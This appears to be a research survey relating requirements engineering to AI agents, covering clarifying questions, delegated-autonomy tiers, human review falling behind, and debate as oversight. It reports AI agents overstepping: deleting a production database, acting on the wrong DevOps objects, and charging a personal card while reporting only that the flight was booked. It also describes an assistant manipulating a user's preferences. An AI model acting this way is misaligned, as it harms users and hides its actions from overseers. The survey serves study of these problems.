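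A question helps only if the client can answer it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that answerable questions tend to be about things the user can observe, such as the address shown in an error message, and not about the program's internal state. A shop owner probably can't say whether the payment company treats a repeated request as a new order, but can say whether customers have complained of paying twice. Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask questions that are both relevant and answerable. An agent assisted by CLARITI solved about as many tasks as one assisted by GPT-5, and CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions per task while GPT-5 asked 5.1. GPT-5 also played the user and could see the full report, so "answerable" meant that the report contained the answer. Real users may know less or more than the report contains.

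Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, train agents directly on the trade-off. They point out that an answer can be informative without being useful. Suppose an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but wouldn't help with the choice, whereas asking about a deadline for arrival would. During training, the system continues the same conversation several times, sometimes asking a particular question first and sometimes leaving the agent to carry on. The question's value is the difference between the average results:

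value of asking = average result after asking − average result after carrying on

A small added model learns to predict this difference and prompts the agent to ask when the prediction is positive. With Qwen3-4B, a small language model, the method had the highest average score in all ten settings tested, beating the best alternative by up to 13.2 points. So agents can learn when to ask. Trinh and colleagues also improved a model's questions by training it on their score. But CLEAT's training compares conversations in which the user has the same hidden goal. A simulated user can easily be given the same goal again, but a person who changes their mind after the first conversation no longer has it.

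### Clients who don't have the answer

The simulated users in these experiments are unusually well informed. In *LHAW* the user has the deleted text, and Trinh and colleagues rejected any gap that didn't have exactly one correct answer. The clients Parnas and Clements described would often have no such answer. The simulated owners in TiGanEval were more realistic in this respect, because they could describe only the symptoms they had seen.

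*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines what real users leave out of their queries. Three junior researchers used an AI research assistant for two weeks, and Wen and colleagues selected 203 cases in which one of them had rewritten a query after reading the assistant's answer. In 176 cases, the final query included information missing from the first. Of these, 45% had lacked limits such as a period or place, 37% a technical term, and 33% a preference about the answer. We can't tell from the logs whether the researchers could have supplied these details if the assistant had asked at the start. A researcher who didn't know the technical term couldn't have supplied it, and may have learned it from the first answer.

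Wen and colleagues also gave shortened queries to three AI research assistants. The assistants mostly filled the gaps with assumptions from their training instead of asking. Their reports still cited sources properly but met the users' needs less well. In the engineers' terms, the reports would pass much of verification but fail validation.

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) examines how well an assistant can do when the user starts with only a vague idea. It treats the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of someone who must act without seeing the full situation. The assistant cannot directly see the user's true requirement, which stays fixed, or what the user can currently express, which becomes more specific during the conversation. A simulated shopper might begin with "I need something to keep him busy" when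 the true requirement is a particular toy excavator for children aged three and over.

After each exchange, the assistant ranks 15 possible tasks in a separate conversation that the user doesn't see. It succeeds if the true task is ranked first when it decides to start work. Guessing at random would succeed about 7% of the time. Fourteen models averaged 22% on shopping, 28% on professional work and 32% on computer tasks. Dai and colleagues report that people who took the assistant's place did better than every model, reaching 48%, though a few models exceeded 48% on one type of task. Longer conversations alone didn't help much. GPT-5.4 usually started work within about two turns, while the smallest Qwen model took between six and nine and identified the right product only 16% of the time. The researchers had turned the models' reasoning off or to its lowest setting, so the models may be capable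 of more.

This is one of the few comparisons with people. It suggests that human implementers also find it hard to work out what a vague client wants, and that models are worse at it only in degree. But the toy excavator was there to be found from the start, while in other cases the wish doesn't exist until the client sees something.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, give the example of someone who asks for a personal essay and dislikes the first draft without knowing why. The assistant asks what tone they want, and they can't say. The next draft is too intimate, and the one after that too distant. Only then does the writer realise that they want an essay that reveals something personal but stays emotionally restrained. In the model that Kim and colleagues propose, the user's set of wishes, I, grows as the conversation goes on:

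I₀ ⊆ I₁ ⊆ … ⊆ I_T

At any moment, the user can express only wishes already in the set. The assistant can add a wish to it by asking about that wish directly or by showing something that satisfies it. For example, a user who wants "an animal" in a drawing may see a dog, realise that they want a pet, and later settle on a cat.

Kim and colleagues simulated such users with a language model and tested assistants on writing and drawing. When instructed to help users discover what they want, the Llama model did worse. It mainly asked open questions that the simulated users couldn't answer, and the share of wishes it uncovered in drawing tasks fell from 46% to 40%. Qwen, given the same instructions, offered concrete options, and its share in creative writing rose from 35% to 39%. Training the models on the simulated users helped further in most tests. In a study with 75 real people, 84% of those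 who used the trained model rated the conversation at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original. If the study's three groups were equal in size, the difference is one person. The trained model's users finished sooner on the whole.

Engineers would recognise this as prototyping, and AI may be better at it because it can produce three drafts in the time an engineer needs for one. The shop's agent could show the owner two versions of the page for unresolved payments, one asking customers to wait and the other letting them cancel, since the owner may have no opinion until they see both.

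But whoever chooses the drafts also influences the wish. Kim and colleagues assume that users discover only preferences they were already inclined to have, but acknowledge that real users may form their wishes entirely during the conversation, which would give the assistant more influence over the result. Human analysts have this influence too, as Mohanani and colleagues noted about interviews. The AI's influence may be less varied, however, because the same model may offer much the same options to thousands of shops, while two analysts would probably sketch different pages for the same shop. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants found the trained model's options "a bit standardised".

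### Who decides what to ask?

By asking questions, the agent can do part of the analyst's job. When the agent notices a gap and the owner has an answer, the owner makes the decision, as the engineers' model requires. Better training should make this happen more often. But before asking, the agent has to judge which questions are worth the owner's time, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be and for whom.

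Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fault would cost the shop £100 and its customers £1,000 in total. If the fault has a 5% chance of happening, its expected cost is £5 for the shop alone and £55 for the shop and customers together. If an interruption costs £10, the agent will ask only if it counts the customers' losses. Whether to count them is a value judgement, and the agent can't leave that judgement to the owner without interrupting the owner.

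Someone also has to decide how reluctant the agent should be to interrupt the user, and unless the owner does so in the agent's instructions, the developer's default applies here too. Pu and colleagues varied this with a note in Sonnet 4.5's standing instructions. When the note described the user as sitting beside the agent and waiting to help, the model asked 266 questions in 300 attempts. When it described a busy executive, the model asked 124, and its average score on the tasks' checkpoints fell from 65% to 56%. The harness also affects how often agents ask. In *AM-Bench*, agents in one harness asked for information in 27% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 9% to 11% in the other three.

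Human analysts also choose their questions, but they normally write down what they assumed, so the client can object. An agent could likewise deliver its work with a list of the choices it made without asking. The owner would then see "customers can cancel while a payment is unresolved" and could change it. Such a list would take little effort and would return many small decisions to the client. It wouldn't have caught the double charge, because an agent that never thought about lost replies wouldn't have listed any assumption about them.

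## What changes when requirements arrive while the AI is already acting?

The owner can object to a list of assumptions delivered with the work, but if the agent has already changed the live checkout, customers may have paid twice before the owner reads the list. In a staged project the client can object earlier, because client and implementer agree on the requirements before the implementer builds and tests the product, and the client accepts it before anyone relies on it. An AI agent has already been built and tested when its owner gives it a task and it starts work. The developer's tests can't have covered that task, because nobody had thought of it yet.

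AI researchers often treat alignment as something to finish before release. *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026) describes them collecting people's feedback, adjusting the model and then deploying it. But users' intentions are rarely complete or stable by then.

The client can sometimes still accept the work before it is used. If the agent writes a retry module, the owner can try it on a test copy of the shop before accepting it, as any client might. The owner has no such chance when an action takes effect at once, such as sending a refund, deleting a database or emailing customers.

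### What the client loses

Sign-off lets a client refuse a plan while it is still easy to change. Many agents instead ask permission before each command. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from Anthropic that users of Claude Code approve 93% of these requests, and that Anthropic introduced a more automatic mode partly because people tire of approving them. Most of the requests may well deserve approval, but the user sees only one step at a time. The shop owner couldn't tell from a request to edit a payment file that customers would pay twice.

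In ordinary projects, people also review a requested change, working out what else it would affect and updating the documents that depend on it. A message sent to an agent mid-task can take effect without this review.

The review matters most when the new wish conflicts with an old one. Suppose the repaired checkout meets the requirement R₁, that no order is charged more than once. Just before a weekend sale, the owner tells the agent looking after the checkout that customers whose payment fails must be able to try again straight away. Call this R₂. An analyst would look for a specification, S, that delivers both:

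S, K ⊢ R₁ and R₂

The domain knowledge, K, now includes a ten-minute delay in the payment records. When a payment times out, the records don't yet show whether it failed or whether only the reply was lost. If the checkout lets the customer pay again at once, it will charge some people twice. If it makes everyone wait ten minutes, it will turn away people whose payment did fail. No S satisfies both requirements unless the shop changes something in its environment, for instance by moving to a payment company that ignores repeated requests. The analyst would take this problem to the owner before anyone worked on the code.

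### Requirements that may give way

Engineers studied this problem long before language models, because some systems have to keep running while their surroundings change. GridStix, a river sensor network, switches between communication technologies depending on the state of its batteries and the depth of the water. In *Requirements-Aware Systems*, Sawyer, Bencomo and colleagues credit Fickas and Feather (1995) with pioneering requirements monitoring, in which a program compares the running system with its requirements. When the two diverge, engineers or the system itself can look for the reason and adapt.

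A monitor can detect that a requirement has failed, but somebody must also decide which failures are tolerable. Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues, in *RELAX*, designed a language for recording those decisions. In one of their examples, an office keeps the contact lists on Alice's phones and computer the same. The original requirement is strict: the devices synchronise when she enters and every 30 minutes afterwards. A network fault could make that impossible, so the engineers loosen it. In RELAX's vocabulary, with its operators in capitals, the result is roughly this:

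> The office SHALL synchronise Alice's devices AS EARLY AS POSSIBLE AFTER she arrives, and then at intervals AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO 30 minutes.

The full version also names the conditions that matter, such as where Alice is, and the sensors that measure them.

RELAX gives such statements a precise meaning through fuzzy logic, in which a condition can hold to a degree between 0 and 1. For the interval *t* between synchronisations, the degree *m* is 1 at 30 minutes and falls steadily on either side. The engineers choose the exact curve. One possibility is

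m(t) = 1 / (1 + |t − 30| / 10)

which gives 0.5 for an interval of 40 minutes and 0.25 for an interval of an hour. The system should therefore prefer 40 minutes to 60, but an hour doesn't break the requirement.

So the operators set an ideal and a direction, but no hard limit. The limits come from other requirements, called invariants, which the engineers leave strict. Whittle and colleagues let the people with a stake in the system decide, with an engineer's help, whether each requirement must always hold. Their larger example is a smart home for Mary, who is 65 and has high blood pressure. The home monitors how much fluid she drinks and may let her fall short of the minimum for a while, but it must make sure she reaches it eventually. Her fridge has to identify as many food packages as possible, rather than all of them, so the home can use its resources elsewhere in an emergency.

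Nobody approves each choice Mary's home makes, but someone with the authority to decide has already set which requirements may be relaxed, and in which direction. Sign-off still happens before use, and it covers a range of behaviours instead of just one.

Bencomo, Whittle and colleagues (2010), in *Requirements reflection*, wanted to go further and let a running program examine, explain and modify its own requirements. Sawyer and colleagues sketch how this might work. The system would keep a model of its goals and assumptions in memory, where it could add, delete or replace them, and would link the model to the software's structure so that changing one changed the other. This could restore the consistency check. For example, if a web service becomes too slow, switching to an equivalent one may raise costs or weaken security. Developers can weigh those effects because they have all the requirements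 in front of them, and a system that kept the same requirements in memory might do so by itself.

This was a research agenda, and at the time Sawyer and colleagues knew of no program that monitored RELAX requirements in a running system. Of four levels of uncertainty, they excluded the highest, at which nobody can sketch the possible futures, because they didn't expect any system to adapt successfully there. *Foreword* (Sawyer, Bencomo and colleagues, 2010) summarises a workshop on the subject. Its participants ended unsure whether self-adaptive systems could handle events that nobody foresaw at design time. One group concluded that people who add requirements to a running system need guidance on how to define them and constraints on when they may add them.

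Today's agents have already gone beyond part of that agenda, since they accept new requirements in ordinary language from people who have been given no guidance. They generally lack the other part, an agreed record of which requirements may be relaxed. An owner who asks an agent to get the checkout ready for the sale hasn't marked anything as an invariant. If asked, the owner would probably name a few at once, such as never charging a customer twice and never losing an order. These could go into the agent's standing instructions and would serve for many tasks. But Alice's engineers could decide what may be relaxed by going through a finished list of requirements, while the owner of a general-purpose agent would have to decide it for wishes that don't exist yet.

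### When nobody states the agent's authority

An instruction can also leave open how far the agent may go to carry it out. In one of Long and Chilton's examples, a user asks an agent to book a flight to a conference. The agent tries the company's payment account, finds that it has expired, and uses the personal card that the user once saved on the booking page. It reports only that the flight is booked. The request to book a flight didn't give the agent permission to choose who pays.

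The consequences can be much worse. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 case at a company called PocketOS, where an agent was reportedly working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. Its instruction didn't confine it to the copy. The agent deleted the company's production database and backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

To find out how often agents overstep, Ji and colleagues wrote 69 tasks in DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. Typical tasks are deleting an old branch of the code, undoing a release or silencing an alarm. Each is based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the documented behaviour of a tool. For every task, they kept the system and the correct action the same and varied only the instruction, in three respects:

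- how clearly it states the intended action (four levels)
- how precisely it identifies the object to act on (four levels, from a full and unique name to something like "the old one")
- whether the action affects a contained area or a shared, live system (two levels)

This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task and 2,208 instructions in all. Five model-harness combinations attempted them in isolated test environments, with permission requests switched off. A program then compared the system before and after each attempt. It recorded a *safe success* if the agent had done only what was intended, and an *overstep* if the agent had acted on the wrong object or done something broader or more destructive than necessary.

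| Harness and model | Safe success (% of runs) | Overstep (% of runs) | Overstep (% of runs in which the agent acted) | Asked a question (% of runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 58.5 | 38.3 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 55.8 | 44.5 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 32.2 | 56.0 | 10.5 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 32.6 | 67.8 | 31.8 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 55.8 | 1.7 |

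The abstract gives the violation rate as 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but that range counts only runs in which the agent acted. Over all runs, the rate is 27% to 46%. The agents usually overstepped when they acted, but three of the five held back in about half of their runs, often to ask a question.

Uncertainty about the object did the most damage. When the instruction named the object fully, 68% of the runs in which agents acted were safe successes. With the vaguest descriptions, only 9% were, and in 75% the agent acted on something it shouldn't have touched. Several objects fitted those descriptions, so an agent that didn't ask could only guess. Agents asked more often as the descriptions became vaguer. They may find it easy to ask which object the user means, since they can see the candidates.

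The agents reacted to how much the instruction left out, but the possible harm made almost no difference to whether they acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained areas and in 64.0% on shared or live systems. An agent deciding whether to ask a question should weigh the possible loss from a mistake against the burden of asking, so a larger possible loss should make it ask at a lower level of doubt.

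The overall rates depend on the mix of instructions, and 24 of the 32 versions of each task leave the object uncertain to some degree. Real users may be clearer. Only one version of each task was written by hand, and the rest were produced by substituting phrases, so some may read unnaturally. Ji and colleagues also didn't test human engineers, who might also delete the wrong thing when told to delete "the old one". One of the incidents behind their tasks, GitLab's accidental deletion of its own production database in 2017, happened years before coding agents existed.

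Two of the three models are small versions, and larger ones may do better. But DeepSeek-v4 had the highest rates of both safe successes and oversteps over all runs, because it acted far more often than the others and almost never stopped to ask.

### Changing one's mind

Ji and colleagues gave each agent a single instruction. Over weeks of use, instructions accumulate, and earlier ones can stay in effect after they have served their purpose. In Long and Chilton's continuation of the flight example, the user tells the agent to use their personal card just this once, planning to claim the money back from their employer. On the next trip the agent suggests the same card, and the user, in a hurry, accepts. After a few more trips the user is regularly lending money to their employer, though nobody decided on that arrangement.

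In RELAX, the engineers would have written down the condition that justifies the exception, so the system could detect when that condition no longer held. Long and Chilton suggest a similar check in conversation, where the agent asks whether to switch back once the company account works again. They also recommend letting users see and edit the preferences and permissions an agent has stored. Both measures take little effort and return the decision to the client, though *SPEAR* is a position paper and reports no test of them.

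Little research addresses this part of the problem. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers on building and maintaining agents and found that only 26 contributed to requirements engineering, the fewest for any stage of development. In one of the reviewed studies, 17 experienced developers described revising what they ask of agents by maintaining files of instructions and adjusting the list of prohibited actions, but the study did not test whether this worked. The review identifies three open questions: how the people concerned agree on a revision, how to rank conflicting requests, and how to check a change against behaviour that people have already accepted.

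The TiGanEval experiment provides some evidence on the last of these. Its agents revised their work after complaints, and breaking something that had worked was seldom the main cause of failure. But the true requirements stayed the same throughout, so the experiment can't show what agents do when an owner's new wish contradicts an old one.

### Specifying what the agent may do

A client who can't approve each task in advance may still be able to approve the agent's powers. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) propose a requirements document that sets out what people may delegate to the system, with how much authority, under what supervision, and how they take control back. They call this set of decisions the *delegated-autonomy boundary*. They argue that developers now bury these decisions in prompts and tool settings, where the people affected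 can't review them.

Arora and colleagues' main example is a system that prepares hospital patients for discharge. One agent reconciles the patient's medication records, another deals with insurers and appointments, and a third drafts instructions for the patient to take home. A coordinating agent assigns the work and looks for contradictions. They sort the system's possible actions into three tiers. The last column of the table applies the same idea to the shop.

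| Tier | At the hospital | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: the agent acts without review | Read the patient's chart, compare medication lists, look up appointments | Read the payment logs, try changes on a test copy |
| Advisory: the agent proposes, a person approves | Draft discharge instructions and flag discrepancies in medication for a clinician | Change the live checkout, refund a customer |
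| Prohibited: the agent never acts, whatever anyone tells it | Sign discharge orders, send instructions to the patient, change standing medication orders | Delete payment records, change the bank account that receives the money |

The document also says when the system must stop. The system gives up control, for example, if information missing from the chart hasn't turned up after two hours. When agents contradict each other, the coordinator passes the matter to a clinician instead of choosing between them. If the hospital installs a new model, it must retest the boundaries between the tiers and get clinical sign-off.

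Before any of this, the team has to justify using an agent. For the hospital, it would commit in advance to reducing discharge delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. Arora and colleagues apply the same test to a code-review agent and reject the agent because a simpler program built on a language model would be enough.

The proposal does for actions roughly what RELAX does for requirements. Nobody can list everything an owner might one day want, but an agent can act only through a limited number of accounts, files and tools, and people can decide beforehand what it may do with them. A hospital's clinicians are entitled to make these decisions, and they understand what depends on them. This would restore the sign-off lost with the staged project, but the sign-off would cover the agent's authority instead of its task.

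The proposal has not been tested yet. Arora and colleagues developed it with advice from two senior practitioners, and they name trials on real systems as the next step. Their hospital and its figures are illustrations. Ge and colleagues describe tests of a related mechanism in simulated personnel and DevOps work, where a program around the agent's tools blocks an action until certain conditions hold. For example, a request to pay a bonus must identify the employee, the amount and the reason, and the agent has to ask for whatever is missing. But people had written those conditions in advance, so the tests don't show whether a hospital or a shop would write good ones.

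Sorting the actions may be harder than it looks in the table. A coding agent's most useful tool is usually the command line, which can read a log or erase a disk, so the tiers have to apply to effects rather than tools. In Ji and colleagues' tests, agents went beyond the necessary scope in 14% to 38% of runs when the task concerned a single object, such as a branch or a file. In the two groups of tasks that concerned shared infrastructure for live services, they did so in 60% and 77% of runs. An action on shared infrastructure can look local and still affect everything connected to it. Permitted actions can also do harm in combination, and Arora and colleagues would require a check before any sequence that changes the outside world.

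The advisory tier depends on the judgment of the person who approves changes. The owner would have seen the original retry module as a proposed change to the live checkout, and would presumably have approved it because they had asked for it. This kind of boundary might have protected PocketOS's database, but it wouldn't have protected the shop's customers from a change the owner wanted.

The tiers also don't settle which of two conflicting wishes the agent should follow. Suppose the owner has let the agent switch the "try again" button on and off without asking, and is on a flight when payments start timing out on the first evening of the sale. If the agent leaves the button on, it follows the latest instruction but some customers pay twice, while turning it off keeps the older promise but loses sales. The agent can't avoid the choice by waiting for the owner to land, because the button will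 be on or off in the meantime.

A general rule could decide the matter, such as "later instructions replace earlier ones" or "a prohibition stands until someone withdraws it". These two rules give opposite results here, and the better one depends on the shop. A phone-case shop might accept a few refunds for a busy evening, while a jeweller probably wouldn't. If the owner hasn't chosen a rule, the agent follows its developer's default or its own estimate of what the owner would say.

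A good analyst would have spotted this conflict when the owner's message arrived, before any payment failed. An agent could do the same by comparing each new instruction with the standing ones and reporting any clash while the owner could still reply. Some conflicts would still go unnoticed until the agent was acting and the owner was out of reach. A human manager left in charge of the shop would face these too, but the owner would have appointed that manager to use their own judgement, which the engineers' model doesn't require of a programmer.

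## What changes when the implementer is more capable than the client?

Most of an engineer's clients can't check the engineer's work. A town council that orders a bridge can't check the calculations, yet nobody concludes that it has lost control of the bridge. An owner who leaves an AI in charge of a sale because the AI would handle it better might be in the same position, since people who can't do a piece of work often can't check it either. A critic of the engineering comparison could see a danger in this, but being unable to check the work doesn't by itself make the owner's situation different from that of an engineer's client.

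### What protects a client who can't check a bridge

The council can pay another firm to check the design rather than trust the engineer's ability and goodwill. For a large bridge, a public authority may insist on such a check. The checker needs roughly the same skill as the designer and must have nothing to lose by reporting a mistake.

Building codes and liability also help. A code records what engineers have learned from earlier structures, including those that collapsed, so an inspector can check a drawing against it without being able to design the bridge. If the bridge cracks, the firm may have to pay for the damage and the engineer may lose the right to practise, so both have a reason to be careful even when nobody is looking.

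The town council, not the engineer, decides whether the town needs a bridge. Engineers may have strong views, but the council also hears from residents, the treasurer and the ferry company.

Suppose an AI could design bridges better than any engineer or other available checker. Independent checking would still be useful at first, because checking often takes less skill than designing. Someone who could never have found a proof may be able to follow it, and a shop owner who can't write a payment module can count the charges on an order. But if nobody can follow the reasons for a design, a checker can say little more than that it looks unusual. Another AI might be skilled enough to check it, but if its training was similar, it may make the same mistakes.

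A design code works as long as new designs resemble the ones its authors knew. Liability may still work when they don't, because a court can see that a bridge has fallen without understanding its design, and the law can make a company pay without proof of carelessness. The AI has no savings or licence to lose, so its developer or operator would have to pay. That company would have a good reason to be careful, but it might not be able to check the AI's work either. It could still put conventional safeguards around the AI or decide not to use it. Liability does little about harm that nobody notices, or harm too great for any company to pay for.

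The shop's AI already does both the analyst's job and the programmer's. If it is also more capable than the client, the client may be unable to tell whether the result meets the need, and the AI may change what the client wants.

### Midas and the limits of a precise wish

In *Superintelligence Safety*, Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019) compare the owners of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in nearly every respect, to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. They think Midas didn't state his requirement precisely enough. They see the same problem in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence that is told to make paperclips and uses up the whole world to make them.

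Writing the requirements in formal logic would remove some of the ambiguity, but somebody would still have to say which objects in the world count as paperclips. The specification might also leave something out, and Kaindl and Ferdigg know of no general way to prevent that. They doubt that anyone can specify requirements for a superintelligence perfectly.

More precise wording would have helped Midas only if he had thought of food. In Ovid's version of the story, the god is sorry that Midas hasn't asked for something better, but grants the wish anyway. An implementer trying to do what Midas wanted would have asked whether he wanted his food to turn to gold too. An intent-aligned AI should avoid this kind of failure, and it should get better at avoiding it as it becomes able to foresee more.

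A client can often validate a result without understanding how the implementer achieved it. Midas didn't need to know how the gold was made to see that he couldn't eat it. He was lucky, because he discovered his mistake at his next meal and the god let him undo the wish. Validation becomes difficult when the result takes years to appear or when only an expert would recognise it.

Suppose an AI renegotiates all the shop's supplier contracts, and costs fall by a tenth. The owner can see the saving but not whether the shop would survive the loss of its main supplier, and may not find out until that supplier goes bankrupt. If a human consultant had negotiated the contracts, the owner could have paid another consultant to read them.

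Kaindl and Ferdigg also ask whether the theory of their field covers a superintelligence at all. They start from a revision of Zave and Jackson's formula by Jureta and colleagues, which in simplified form is

K, P |~ G, Q, A

K is again what the engineers assume about the world, and P is the plan they are looking for. G stands for the clients' goals, Q for the qualities they want, such as speed, and A for their preferences, including which wishes are optional. The symbol |~ is weaker than ⊢ because new information can overturn the conclusion. The formula includes only people's goals, but Kaindl and Ferdigg expect a superintelligence to form new goals of its own while it is running. They call for a new theory that would include these goals and require them to agree with people's, but they don't supply one.

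They expect existing theory to cover restrictions on what the machine can do, such as confining it or shutting it down when a test detects danger, but they think requirements for its motives would be much harder to write. In a later paper, Kaindl and Ferdigg add that current safety standards deal mainly with functions that fail, whereas a superintelligence could be dangerous even if every function worked. Neither paper reports an experiment.

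### When checkers run out of time

Checkers can also fall behind an implementer no better than they are if it produces more work than they can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the engineers' output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, sets of proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before adding them to the shared code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

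Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI accounts for a 1.46-fold increase, though the size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using it. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Approximate share of pull requests with | At the start | By the end |
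|---|---|---|
| A review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | 50% | 50% |
| A review by an AI | 19% | 84% |

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in code quality. Developers reversed about the same share of changes as before, and there was no burst of bug fixes after AI-written changes. The company may not have needed all that human review, but the study can't rule out a slower decline in quality. Developers reverse a change only if somebody notices a fault, and He and colleagues warn that their measures miss hidden defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain.

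The reviewers in the study were short of time, but the study doesn't show that the AI's work was too difficult for them. After the announcement, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than comparable changes and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance. A company can fix a shortage of reviewing time by hiring more reviewers or writing less code. This company instead moved much of the reviewing to AI, and late in the study began approving some changes automatically. So a client can lose much of the protection of independent human review well before AI becomes more capable than the reviewers.

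AI reviewers don't necessarily solve the shortage. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which developers who had adopted AI review had no less difficulty keeping up. The teams with the heaviest loads may have been the first to adopt it, so this doesn't show that AI review is useless. Some developers no longer want human review at all. The paper quotes a rule that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

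### Can weaker judges check stronger models?

A client's lack of skill to check the work is harder to fix than a lack of time. Researchers call the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors *scalable oversight*. One proposal is debate, in which AI systems argue about an answer in front of a weaker judge, either a person or another AI.

Most users don't hear such a debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer to the judge in a *consultancy*, where one model argues for an answer and nobody argues against it. In earlier experiments, where researchers gave the consultant the wrong answer to defend half the time, judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate. An ordinary assistant presumably defends a wrong answer less often, so these results may exaggerate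 the user's disadvantage.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) made a fairer comparison by letting the stronger model defend an answer it produced itself. The comparison used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. In the consultancy condition, the model argued for its answer and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the debate condition, the stronger model also played a critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer.

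A judge that accepts every answer can have high accuracy if most answers are right. Elasky and colleagues therefore calculated an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, separately for right and wrong answers and averaged the two. If 60% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts every answer has an accuracy of 60%, but its F1 score is 75% for right answers and zero for wrong ones, which averages to 37.5%.

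| Task | Stronger model (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
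| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |

The critic helped in three of the five pairs, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. Even Gemini 3 Flash, which could solve only one puzzle in eight by itself, judged better with a critic. The changes in the other two pairs were small and could easily be due to chance. In those pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge did much less checking of its own once the critic had given its opinion. The judge summarised that opinion instead of testing it, a mistake that a client who gets a second opinion can also make.

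Elasky and colleagues also found that further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit, so a single critique provides most of the benefit with less work. They stress that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. They used tasks whose answers a program could check, and they don't know whether the method works on other tasks. They cite earlier research in which every oversight method tested succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

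The critic was the same model that produced the answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about an implementer that is more capable than every checker. It does show that a weaker judge can sometimes make good use of a checker as capable as the implementer.

People can benefit from debate too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges considered ten scientific and technological discoveries that call for expert knowledge. Their accuracy rose from 41% before the debates to 58% afterwards, though about four in ten judgements were still wrong. For weaker AI judges, the results ranged from significant gains in accuracy to losses.

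These judges all decided whether an answer was correct, which is only part of validation. Suppose a reliable critic tells the owner that the new supplier contracts save a tenth of the shop's costs and carry a 4% yearly risk of ruin. The critic has explained what the owner couldn't see, but the owner still has to decide whether the saving is worth the risk. A good critic lets a less capable client make that decision, as long as the client's view of what matters is still their own.

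### When the implementer can change the wish

Engineers usually hold the requirement fixed while they look for a design that meets it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what happens when the AI's actions can change the requirement. Suppose Alice, for health reasons, asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If she later tells it to forget that and order fast food, it can't obey both instructions.

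Now suppose that training has rewarded the assistant for Alice's eventual satisfaction. It may have learned that calming her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat salad. She ends up eating fast food and is truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified by this outcome at the start. With invented numbers, where zero is the value of having no assistant, her evaluations might be:

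| What the assistant does | Judged by Alice's original preferences | Judged by her preferences after reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to healthy food | 6 | −5 |
| Reassures her and orders fast food | −10 | 10 |

If the assistant keeps to healthy food, Alice keeps her original preferences and rates the result 6. If it reassures her, she acquires the new ones and rates the result 10. An assistant that maximises her eventual satisfaction will therefore reassure her, while one that follows her original preferences will not, even though both are satisfying Alice's preferences.

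Carroll and colleagues write θ for everything about a person that affects how they evaluate an outcome, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The person's evaluation of one step is then R_θ, and over H steps the AI should maximise

R_θ(step 1) + R_θ(step 2) + … + R_θ(step H)

But somebody has to choose which θ to use. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible definitions of alignment.

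| Definition | Which preferences count | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each step | The AI gains by making the person easier to satisfy |
| Final | Those the person ends up with | Earlier objections don't count at all |
| Initial | Those the person started with | The person may be unable to change their mind for good reasons |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI gets no credit for helping the person develop better ones |
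| Constrained real-time | The current ones, but the AI may not affect how they develop | The AI may have almost nothing left to do |
| Myopic | The current ones, looking only one step ahead | Some harmful influence pays off immediately |
| Privileged | A set that someone has declared correct | Someone has to choose the set |
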